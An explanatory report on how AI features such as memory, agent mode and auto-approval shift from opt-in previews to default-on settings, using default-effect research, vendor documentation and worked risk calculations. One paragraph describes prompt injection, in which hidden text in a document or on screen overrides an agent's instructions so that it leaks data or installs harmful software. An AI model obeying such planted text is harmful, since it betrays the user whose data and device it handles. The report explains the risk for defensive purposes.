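# How AI autonomy features move from opt-in previews to default-on settings

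## What a default is and which AI features are at issue

A default is the setting that applies to someone who makes no choice. In AI products, defaults now determine whether an assistant remembers earlier conversations, may run commands without approval, and can carry out a task of several steps by itself. Companies have often released such features first as a preview (also called a beta), a version offered for testing with weaker guarantees that a user or administrator had to turn on. They later made a default change, switching the features on for everyone who had not objected. By July 2026 the practice was familiar enough to be discussed on public radio. In WBUR's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026), the host Scott Tong and the WIRED writer Reece Rogers discussed whether people should have to opt out of AI features themselves, using Meta's now-paused image generator for Instagram as the example.

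*Can Indifference Make the World Greener?* (Egebark and Ekström, 2013) describes an experiment with default settings on 25 printers at a large Swedish university. Initially, the printers used one side of the paper unless the user clicked for double-sided printing in a pop-up window. Egebark and Ekström then reversed the default, so that single-sided printing required the click. Users could still choose either option, but paper use fell by 15 percent, starting on the day of the switch.

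Before the switch, double-sided printing was opt-in, meaning it was off until the user turned it on. Afterwards it was default-on, or opt-out, meaning it was on until the user turned it off. With active choice, no option is preselected and the user has to choose. A printer built that way would hold every job until the user selected one side or two. The US Department of Agriculture once tried something close to this. *A digital pop-up significantly lowers office-wide printing costs* (Office of Evaluation Sciences, 2015) describes a dialogue box that appeared when employees sent a single-sided job. They had to click again to print it, and the system deleted the job after five minutes without a click. This was a prompted choice but not a fully active one, because people who printed on both sides never saw the box and its wording nudged the others to change their settings.

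Making people choose takes their time and attention. The legal scholar Sunstein (2017), in *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, treats the matter as a kind of cost–benefit analysis, because a default rule spares people from choosing. Opt-in has drawbacks too. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* gives school meals as an example, since an application form only gets in the way if a state can enrol eligible children automatically. Default-on is therefore clearly kinder for some services, and it is not a trick in itself.

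Two details of the Swedish experiment matter for AI. First, the old default may never have been anyone's decision. The researchers asked 19 departments to take part and 18 agreed, which Egebark and Ekström read as a sign that the departments had simply kept whatever setting the printer arrived with. Second, each user had little at stake. In the economists' model, a person overrides the default only when the gain outweighs the effort, and here the effort was a few seconds, so the default mainly moves people who barely care. An AI setting can be much harder to override, because the user first has to learn that it exists and then work out what it does. Its effects can also last longer than those of a choice about one printout. A memory setting can shape every later conversation, and a file that an AI deletes may be gone for good.

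### Memory, agent mode and auto-approval

An autonomy feature lets an AI system retain information, choose steps or take actions with less instruction or approval from the user. This report covers three kinds, each of which does a different task that the user would otherwise do.

Memory is information that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who mentions liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT takes the preference into account. Users no longer have to repeat themselves, but they also may no longer decide what is kept. OpenAI distinguishes saved memories, which users explicitly ask ChatGPT to keep, from chat history, where ChatGPT draws on past conversations for whatever seems relevant. OpenAI says that what ChatGPT takes from chat history can change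 over time as it updates what is most useful to remember.

In agent mode, an AI plans and carries out several steps instead of only answering or suggesting. Microsoft's Copilot Actions, an agent for Windows, is meant for chores such as cropping a set of images or renaming a batch of files, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11*. The user describes the result, and the AI chooses the steps and works through the menus itself. OpenAI's Atlas browser makes the same distinction. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, from OpenAI, says that the sidebar is for explaining a page or drafting text, while clicking, navigating and longer sequences require switching to agent mode.

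A permission prompt is an AI agent's request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. In an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a user might always let Claude read their calendar but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation.

Auto-approval lets an agent act without a permission prompt. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair a broken login page. The agent may need to edit a file, download a library and run some tests. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the developer might face three prompts for one repair. With auto-approval, the developer sees no prompts and reads the result at the end, so they no longer judge each action before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier,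 reviews actions before they run, while another mode, bypassPermissions, skips nearly all checks. Both count as auto-approval, but turning on auto mode by default for users the company doesn't know is very different from turning on bypassPermissions for them.

Agent mode and auto-approval are separate settings, though they are easy to confuse because auto-approval is of little use without agent mode. An agent can work through a dozen steps and ask for approval before each one. In an intermediate arrangement, which Anthropic calls Plan Mode, the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out.

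The usual argument for auto-approval starts from approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Anthropic warned in 2025 that people who click "approve" all day may stop looking at what they approve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents and found that they approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience. Reviewing a finished change takes longer than answering a prompt, so the finding supports the idea but does not directly test it. Even before fatigue sets in, displaying a request does not ensure that the user understands it, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes from earlier research on permissions.

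A long run of approvals is therefore hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that it may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. A company that cuts prompts because of its approval figures could be right that users are bored by them but wrong to assume that users consent to the AI acting without asking.

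The main security worry is prompt injection, in which someone tries to make the AI act against the user's wishes by hiding instructions in content it reads. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that malicious text in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install harmful software. The damage depends on what the agent can access and on whether a person or an automated check can intervene before the agent acts on the planted instructions.

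### Installed, visible, active, and free to act without asking

People often mean different things when they call an AI feature "on." A feature is installed when its code or model is present on the device or in the service. It is visible when the user can see a button or menu item for it. It is active when someone, or a default setting, has switched it on. An active feature may or may not need permission before it acts.

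An AI feature can be visible by default without being active by default, as a dispute on the support forum for the Firefox browser shows. A user called bapplegate complained that an update had turned AI features on, after assurances from Mozilla, Firefox's maker, that they would be opt-in. Someone replied that the features were only set to "Available", and that this was opt-in. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines "Available" as meaning that the user sees the feature and can use it, and "Enabled" as meaning that the user has opted in. "Blocked" hides the feature, makes it unusable and removes any AI model that Firefox had already downloaded to the device. By those definitions both people had a point, because the features stayed inactive until the user opted in but stayed visible until the user blocked them. The visibility bothered bapplegate, who had to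 go into the settings to get rid of them.

In Microsoft's agent features for Windows, the last condition can change while the others stay the same. In late 2025, test versions of Windows added a setting called "Experimental agentic features" to the Settings app. It is off by default, and turning it on creates a separate workspace where agents such as Copilot Actions can operate. At first, turning it on also gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. Microsoft says that in later test builds, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests access to those folders, and the user can set each agent to "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". Someone who changes an agent from "Ask every time" to "Allow Always" installs nothing, switches nothing on and sees the same menus as before, but Windows grants the agent's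 next request for the folders without asking.

Each condition has its own default, so "on by default" is incomplete unless it is clear which condition it refers to. A generally available feature, meaning one the company supports as a finished product, can still be off by default. The word "default" can also mislead. In Claude Code's settings files, the mode that asks before most actions is still named "default", although interactive sessions in current versions normally start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

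### Whom a default change can touch

New users who join after a default changes know only the new setting. Existing users who never chose a setting see the product behave differently even though they did nothing. Existing users who did choose have a preference on record, and the company must decide whether to respect it, override it or ask again.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several subscription plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), the effect depended on whether a default had already been set, and by whom. People who had not set a default would see a notice, and their new sessions would start in auto mode. People who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and would keep their setting if they declined. Nothing changed for Team plans whose administrator had already set a default.

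When a settings file has no recorded choice, it doesn't show whether the user wanted the default or never considered it. One developer may have read about Manual mode, liked it and left it alone. Another may never have opened the settings. Neither has left a record, so the same change applies to both. As with the printers, the people who stay with a default include those who prefer it and those who are indifferent. A company can protect the choices it has recorded, but it cannot tell from inaction alone how many of the remaining users were content with the default.

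Sometimes the person who uses a feature is not the person entitled to choose its setting. On a shared Windows computer, only an administrator can turn on the experimental agent features, which then apply to every user. In an organisation, administrators control the settings for its tenant, which is its account in a cloud service. A setting they have not explicitly chosen is called unconfigured and follows the supplier's default. If the supplier changes that default, the feature can become active for the whole workforce without anyone in the organisation deciding to turn it on.

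In all of these cases the software may be identical before and after the change, but its users are different. While the feature was opt-in, everyone who used it, or an administrator acting for them, had found it and turned it on, presumably for some purpose. Once it is on by default, its users include people who have never heard of it and whose files, habits and mistakes may differ greatly from those of the volunteers. A company can therefore test a feature thoroughly on people who asked for it and still know little about how well it will work for people who did not.

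## How a preview feature becomes a default

Companies usually release a large new feature first to their own employees, then to a few invited customers, then to anyone who wants to try it, and finally to everyone as a finished product. Turning the feature on for people who never asked for it is a separate step that often comes last, but some companies have done it while the feature was still a preview.

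### The release stages

During internal use, the team that builds a feature tries it on colleagues, which it can usually decide to do by itself. The team learns whether the feature works at all and which faults show up within days. Employees are easy to reach when something breaks, but they know the product better than almost any customer will.

GitHub (2024), Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, defines a private preview as a release to a limited number of customers without a public announcement. Google Cloud, which rents out computing services, describes similar stages called early access and alpha. The product team usually picks the customers, who normally join by invitation. Those in early access may have to sign a confidentiality agreement for a feature that Google might never release. Google says it uses alphas to check that a feature works and to collect feedback.

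GitHub announces a public preview in its changelog, and may open it to everyone or keep a waitlist. In its licence terms for pre-release software, GitHub warns that the software may delete or corrupt data, limits its own liability to $500, and treats use of the software as consent to the collection of usage data. With more users, a company can measure how often the feature fails, how many people come back to it and what it costs to run. A product manager typically weighs those figures before proposing a full release.

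The same terms forbid use in "any active production environment", which includes processing live customer data. Google Cloud likewise intends its previews for test environments unless it states otherwise. Testers who follow these rules never try the feature on the work where a mistake would do the most harm.

At general availability, Google Cloud opens a feature to all customers, calls it ready for production use and, where applicable, covers it with a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about reliability. A company owes its customers more at this stage, so its security and legal teams usually have a say as well. If the company later makes the feature default-on, the feature will also be on for customers who did nothing to enable it, though the contract terms need not change. The company typically tracks how many people use the feature and how many turn it off. The product team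 often decides whether to make a feature default-on, although some companies also require an internal risk review.

Published definitions give little detail about what a feature must achieve to leave preview. An archived GitHub page from 2021 described a generally available feature as "fully tested" but did not name any tests. Google Cloud says previews last about six months on average but gives no threshold for leaving preview. Microsoft is a little more specific about the experimental agent features in Windows, saying it will add more granular security and privacy controls before general availability. It does not list those controls or say whether the setting will still be off by then.

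None of these pages gives a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of testers, or includes the default setting in its criteria. Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020), which announced a cut from four launch stages to two, explained that stages are meant to inform users about a product's support, polish, price and readiness for production, but did not include whether the product is on. GitHub connects launch stage to the default setting in a separate rule for organisations, under which generally available features turn on. Companies may well have stricter internal criteria, but customers cannot check them.

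### Wider availability without a default change, and the reverse

For each feature, Microsoft's release plans give dates for public preview and general availability, and a separate field states whom the feature is enabled for. *Start using Copilot without having to set things up* is the plan for a default change in Business Central, Microsoft's business management software. It lists the feature as enabled for "Users, automatically", sets general availability for 1 October 2024, and gives no public preview date.

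The change affected customers outside the four countries where Microsoft already offered its AI assistant, Copilot, without any setup by an administrator. Elsewhere, Copilot depended on a setting called "Allow data movement", which lets data cross between regions. Microsoft switched that setting on when a customer upgraded to the new version, though an administrator could switch it off again. Microsoft said the benefit was that Copilot no longer needed a one-time setup, but administrators had also decided during that setup whether data could leave the region.

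GitHub changed the default for its Copilot coding agent, which works on programming tasks in the background, while the agent was still in public preview. At first, someone had to opt in each repository, meaning each project's store of code. A month later, GitHub made the agent available by default in all repositories for users who had access to it. At companies with a Copilot Enterprise licence, an administrator still had to turn the agent on before employees could use it.

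A feature's release stage does not reliably predict whether it will be on by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a beta feature that predicts the user's next message in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and was on by default. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes scheduled tasks that an outside event can trigger. These are available to organisations but off until an administrator allows them. The two defaults make sense because scheduled tasks give the AI far more freedom than message prediction does.

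OpenAI widened access to Dots, its personal agents, about nine weeks after announcing them. A Dot keeps working between conversations and can browse the web, send emails or make purchases. When OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026, the only individual subscribers who could have one were those on the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month (*Introducing dots*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release was limited because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

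That made Dots much more widely available, but $20 subscribers still had to set one up themselves. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users create their own Dot and choose which apps to connect it to. A Dot connected only to a calendar can do much less than one connected to email and a payment card.

OpenAI did change the default for organisations. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages, gives the sequence. Dots became generally available to eligible business, education and healthcare customers on 4 November. During what OpenAI called an "admin preview", they stayed off unless an administrator enabled them. On 18 November they became available to employees unless an administrator had opted out. OpenAI had also given administrators two weeks with ChatGPT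 for Word, which was available from 17 September and due to be on by default from 1 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as "enabled by default" for Enterprise customers. This default gave each employee permission to create an agent but did not create one automatically, and the organisation would pay for the agents that employees enabled.

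### Changing a default without new code

A feature flag is a switch, kept on a company's servers, that controls whether a feature in its app is on. The feature's code is already in the app, and when someone opens the app, the server sends the current value of each flag. If a feature's flag is off, the app skips that code. The company can therefore distribute a feature weeks before anyone can use it and turn it on later without an update.

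Flags also let the company do a staged rollout, releasing a feature to a growing percentage of users. A common method converts each account's identifier into a fixed number from 0 to 99. If the company sets the threshold at 5, accounts numbered 0 to 4 get the feature. Raising the threshold to 20 adds accounts 5 to 19, and the first group keeps the feature. If complaints rise, the company can set the threshold back to 0 within minutes.

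An A/B test uses the same machinery to compare two groups of users. The company assigns users to the groups at random and gives only one group the feature or new setting. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in behaviour between the groups probably comes from the change.

A default is often a stored value. To decide whether a feature should run, the software might check for an administrator's choice, then the user's, and use the default if it finds neither. If an employee changes the default for memory from "off" to "on", memory turns on for everyone without a recorded choice, which is also the group that Anthropic moved to auto mode in Claude Code. The change requires no new code, so the feature's automated tests give the same results as before.

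A company that reviews new code carefully could therefore approve a default change with little review, although the change may affect more people than any code the team wrote that year. The change is also easy to reverse, but reversing it only affects what happens afterward and does not restore a file that an agent has deleted or recall an email it has sent.

### Why preview results may not carry over

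People who volunteer for a preview tend to be more skilled than people who get the feature by default, and they choose tasks that suit it. They are also more forgiving because the company warned them that things might break, so they may not report faults that would infuriate other users. According to Forlini, OpenAI described its Pro subscribers to reporters as "really eager early adopters" and credited them with helping to make Dots more reliable.

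An invented example shows how much the difference between volunteers and other users can matter. Suppose an agent that tidies folders sometimes loses a file permanently. In "protected" sessions, the user has a backup and reads the agent's plan, and the agent loses a file in 1 of 100,000 sessions. In "exposed" sessions, the agent works on the only copy and nobody checks the plan, and the rate is 20 in 100,000. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of session is.

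| | Protected sessions | Exposed sessions | Files lost per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview volunteers | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 |
| Everyone, after the default change | 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 20 = 10.5 |

The software is the same in both rows, but the rate is more than five times higher in the second. Based on its preview data, the company would expect 195 lost files over 10 million sessions, but the actual number would be 1,050.

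If the company recorded which sessions were exposed, it could correct for the difference by applying the new shares to the rates it measured. But a million preview sessions would include only 50,000 exposed ones, with about 10 lost files among them. A count that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 37 per 100,000 exposed sessions. The correction also fails for any kind of user who never joined the preview.

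Preview figures can also overstate the harm a feature would cause as a default. Enthusiasts may connect more accounts and attempt more ambitious tasks than casual users would, so they could suffer more harm per session. A company should find out how its volunteers differ from the people it is about to add.

A preview can also be too small to reveal a rare harm. If a harm occurs in 1 of 100,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. That chance is only 63 percent after 100,000 sessions. Reaching 95 percent takes about 300,000 sessions, or 15,000 users with 20 sessions each. With 2,000 such users, the chance that the harm never occurs during the preview is about two in three.

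Even those figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the company hears about every case. If users report only one in ten, the company needs 3 million sessions, or 150,000 users. The figures also hold only if the harm is equally likely in every session. If it affects only people with an unusual arrangement of folders, more sessions from the same testers add little, and the company needs more testers. One case is also too few to establish a rate, and measuring the rate to within about 20 percent takes roughly 100 cases, or 10 million sessions.

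A company running an A/B test could learn within days that a new default increases use and still not know whether it has doubled a rare harm. Suppose the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise in the share of people who use a feature from 10 to 11 percent, it needs about 15,000 people in each group. To detect a doubling of a harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000 sessions, it needs about 2.4 million sessions in each group.

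Rolling out the default in stages deals with self-selection better than a longer preview. The company turns the feature on for a random 1 percent of the users who have never made a choice. If there are 10 million such users, that is 100,000 people, who at three sessions each produce the 300,000 sessions needed for a 1-in-100,000 harm to show up. They are a sample of the people the change will affect, so the rate needs no correction. However, they didn't volunteer, and some of them may be harmed before the company learns anything.

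For a staged rollout to work, the company has to choose the early users at random. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested Dots with selected $20 subscribers in November, before the wider release. A company learns much less from such a test if it picks the keenest users on the cheaper plan instead of drawing names at random. The rollout also has to last long enough for slow problems to appear. A user may notice a deleted file the same day, but a mistaken memory could distort an assistant's answers for months before the user notices. A company that goes from 1 to 100 percent of users in a week would not see that problem in its figures.

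## Estimating how many people a default change reaches

A company has to know how many people will have the feature on to turn a failure rate into an expected number of failures. Before a default change, it can count the people who opted in, but it has to guess how many will opt out. Research on organ donation, pensions and search engines helps with that guess, although most of it isn't about AI.

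### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people must register to become organ donors with countries that presume consent unless someone registers an objection. In the four opt-in countries, the share of people who counted as donors ranged from 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands. In the seven opt-out countries, the lowest share was 86 percent, in Sweden, and most were above 99 percent. The Netherlands had tried to persuade people to register by sending more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, but its rate did not change.

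Countries differ in more than their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent chose to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82 percent stayed with it, and when there was no default, 79 percent chose to donate. Most people were apparently willing to donate when asked, so the opt-in rate understated their willingness. These percentages are rough because the 161 people were split into three groups.

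Being counted as a donor also doesn't mean that a person will donate. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by about 16 percent, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, a much smaller difference than the gap in registrations. Families can object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and hospitals need the capacity to carry out transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

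*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), the classic pension study, examines a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace savings plan. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires but only 11 points higher across the company, according to an early paper by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. The new default applied to people hired after the change, so it reached the workforce slowly. An AI company that also switches a feature on for existing users reaches them without that delay.

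Madrian and Shea also found that many automatically enrolled employees kept the default contribution rate and default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. A default-on AI feature also has smaller defaults, such as what it remembers or which folders it can open, and many users will probably keep those too.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-in and an opt-out version of the same choice. For yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the datasets, the effect was 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ).

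Results varied widely around that average, however. Forty-six of the datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Chance accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Effects tended to be larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. A product manager who added 27 points to an opt-in rate would therefore have little reason to trust the result, especially for AI settings that change in the background, because users may not see the question that people in an experiment like Johnson and Goldstein's see.

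### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons earlier researchers had proposed for why people keep defaults. Changing a setting takes effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, they may treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains.

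To test these explanations, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each cause. Effects were larger in studies where the default looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. Effort made no detectable difference, probably because it varied so little between the studies. It varies a great deal outside the laboratory. In Chile, for example, people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but the country later required a notarised statement.

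Other evidence does point to effort. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools interventions that remove or add friction. Those that changed the effort involved had the largest average effect, 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 across all the interventions. But effort can't fully explain the effect of defaults, because participants in the donor experiment could reverse the default with one click, and it still moved the result by 40 points.

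The recommendation effect may be weaker for AI. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults have less influence on people who distrust whoever set them. A Pew survey found that 59 percent of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, according to Mozilla's chief executive in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026). But distrust leads people to opt out only if they notice there is something to opt out of.

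The third cause may even work against a default change. Existing users are used to having the feature off, so if they notice the change, they may feel that the company has taken something away.

### The dispute over publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. This publication bias is central to a dispute about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data and found an average of 0.04.

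Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Both teams stressed that the effects varied widely. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that an average over such different interventions means little, with or without correction.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) goes further and questions the near-zero averages. About 91 percent of the estimates in the data are positive. The correction models assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. Those results may exist, but the same data would also appear if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot.

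The evidence is stronger for defaults than for most nudges. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or assistance. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, their corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence leaned towards an effect.

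Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their warning, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so the exception is not independent support. It is more informative to compare the two papers' results from trim and fill, a method that estimates the results of missing studies and adds them back. It reduced the average effect for nudges in general to 0.08 but raised the average effect for defaults to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution, because tests for missing studies can give misleading results when effects vary this much.

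The pension research relies on employment records from whole companies, and several teams have found the same jump in participation. The jump is therefore well established, at least for people who face a default passively and can ignore it, but its size in a new setting is uncertain.

### How the effect fades

Even a large jump in participation may have a modest effect on how much people end up saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research had suggested, gave extra savings of 2.6 percent of income. After tracking what happened later, they estimated 0.6 percent.

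They did not dispute that automatic enrolment gets far more people into a plan. The gains shrank partly because employees who had to sign themselves up caught up. A chart in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows participation in such a group rising from about 25 percent after one month to 80 percent after 20 months. In the nine firms, people also left their jobs before they were entitled to all their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

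Opt-in uptake of an AI feature may keep growing even if the company leaves the default alone. If uptake would have risen from 5 percent today to 15 percent in a year without a default change, a company that uses 5 percent as its baseline overstates the number of people the change adds.

Choi and colleagues also found that people refused the yearly increases far more often than earlier research had suggested. An influential study had put acceptance at about 85 percent, but its data for all but one plan ended before the first increase took effect. In 21 plans where the economists could see whether contributions rose, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Acceptance was higher, around 60 percent, at plans run by the investment company Vanguard, possibly because employees there noticed the dates of the increases less.

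For software, this means an opt-out rate from the first week can be badly misleading. A user may leave memory on until the assistant brings up something from an old conversation, and only then look for the setting.

### Search engines and inattention

The closest large experiment in software concerns search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 US desktop users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in that group switched to Bing.

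The economists offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81 percent of the Google users accepted. After the two days, they could change back, but nobody reminded them to.

| Time since the switch | Share still using Bing |
|---|---|
| One week | 66% |
| Two weeks | 60% |
| Two months | 46% |

So the same setting kept almost half of these people on a search engine that hardly any Google user picked when asked. In the exit survey, 38 percent of those who stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to do it. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the whole experiment and concluded that the effort of switching was negligible but that 34 percent of users were persistently inattentive. Making the off switch easier to use doesn't help someone who isn't thinking about it.

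The experiment also separated the effect of the default from the effect of experience. A third group was paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose again. Of the Google users who had switched for $10, 33 percent chose to stay with Bing. Default-on can therefore introduce people to something they turn out to want, and a company could reasonably say the same about memory. To find out, the company would have to ask users to choose again after a trial, as the economists did, because continued use alone doesn't distinguish satisfied users from inattentive ones.

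The participants knew about the switch because they had agreed to it, so people who never learn that an AI setting has changed might switch back less often. The participants also saw the default search engine every time they searched, which made it much harder to overlook than a setting for chat history. They were better educated and richer than American adults in general, and they were people who take paid surveys, which could affect both how they responded to money and how easily they changed a browser setting.

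### What Firefox's off switch can show

Mozilla has published some of the few usage figures for turning AI features off. In early 2026, it added AI Controls to Firefox after a backlash against its plans for AI in the browser. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the controls covered translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews and a sidebar chatbot. Users can block each feature separately or block them all with a single switch, which also applies to future AI features, according to *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*.

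According to Enzor-DeMeo, about 1 percent of users turned AI off completely in the months after the launch, and 3 percent turned off specific features. The Next Web reported the same figures and said the rest "left everything on." The quoted claim is a misreading, because a feature set to "Available" stays inactive until the user opts in, as the reply in the forum thread *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in* pointed out. Someone who never touched AI Controls may therefore have no AI features running, even if all of them are set to "Available."

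The other 96 percent could include people who translate web pages every day, people who have ignored every offer, and people who dislike AI but have never opened the settings. People who left Firefox over its AI plans would not appear in the figures. To measure use, Mozilla would need to count how many people enabled each feature and kept using it, and to measure approval it would need to ask people. Enzor-DeMeo warns against taking the numbers as a sign that people love AI, and says users were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI.

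The figures also poorly predict how many people would opt out of a feature that is already running. Firefox users who blocked a feature were mostly removing an offer to use it. People might be quicker to turn off an agent that had started acting on their files, or slower if they did not know it was there.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a product has 10 million users, and 5 percent of them have turned on its AI feature. The company makes the feature default-on, and 4 percent turn it off. These figures are invented, though 4 percent happens to match the two Firefox groups combined.

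A person is exposed if the feature is on for them, whether or not they know it. A person actively uses the feature if they deliberately give it something to do. Suppose 80 percent of the people who have the feature actively use it while it is opt-in, but only 15 percent do after it becomes the default. Suppose also that an incident, such as a lost file or a leaked detail, happens to 1 person in 10,000 each year.

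| | Opt-in | Default-on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 500,000 | 9,600,000 | 19.2 times |
| People actively using the feature | 400,000 | 1,440,000 | 3.6 times |
| Incidents a year, if the rate applies to everyone exposed | 50 | 960 | 19.2 times |
| Incidents a year, if the rate applies only to active users | 40 | 144 | 3.6 times |

Which row of incidents applies depends on how the feature works. Memory can affect any conversation, so the number of people exposed is the better guide. An agent that acts only when given a task mostly endangers its active users. Auto-approval is in between, because it affects everyone who runs the agent, including those who don't know the setting exists, but nobody else.

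A company that reported only active use would describe this change as a 3.6-fold increase and leave out the 8.16 million people who have the feature on but don't use it. It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and announce 9.6 million "users" in a press release, which would imply that all of them wanted the feature.

When a feature changes from opt-in to default-on, the number of people exposed to it grows by a factor of (1 − *q*)/*p*, where *p* is the share who opt in and *q* the share who opt out. If 5 percent opt in and 4 percent opt out, the factor is 19.2. Doubling the opt-out rate to 8 percent lowers it only to 18.4, while doubling the opt-in rate to 10 percent instead halves it to 9.6. As long as few people opt out, the size of the jump therefore depends mostly on how few had opted in, and it is largest for features that were unpopular or little known as options.

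The calculation assumes a fixed incident rate, which favors the company. In the earlier example of an agent that tidies folders, the rate rose more than fivefold once ordinary users joined the volunteers. If it rose fivefold here, the 50 incidents among exposed people would become 4,800.

### When a default has less hold

People switch away from some defaults much faster than this example assumes. A setting that gets in the way every day keeps reminding people that it exists, which is probably one reason more than half of the paid switchers had left Bing within two months. People get no such regular reminder of a default that shows up only once a year or only when something goes wrong.

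Strong preferences also weaken a default, though some people never act on theirs. In the search experiment, an offer of $1 got 31 percent of Google users to use Bing for two weeks, but at $25 about a quarter still weren't using it. A default could easily decide which search engine the first group uses, while many in the second would presumably change it back as soon as they noticed. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many people would stay with a search engine they liked much less.

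Defaults also have less influence on people who think about a choice. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) combined the results of four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and four pilot studies. They found that defaults had more influence on quick decisions and little or none when people took longer. Expert users have probably thought about the choice in advance. For example, some Claude Code users had already set their own permission mode when Anthropic changed the default.

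A company can allow for all this by repeating the estimate with a much higher opt-out rate. If people abandoned the feature in the illustrative product as quickly as the paid switchers abandoned Bing, 4.6 million of the 10 million would still have it on after two months, about nine times as many as had asked for it.

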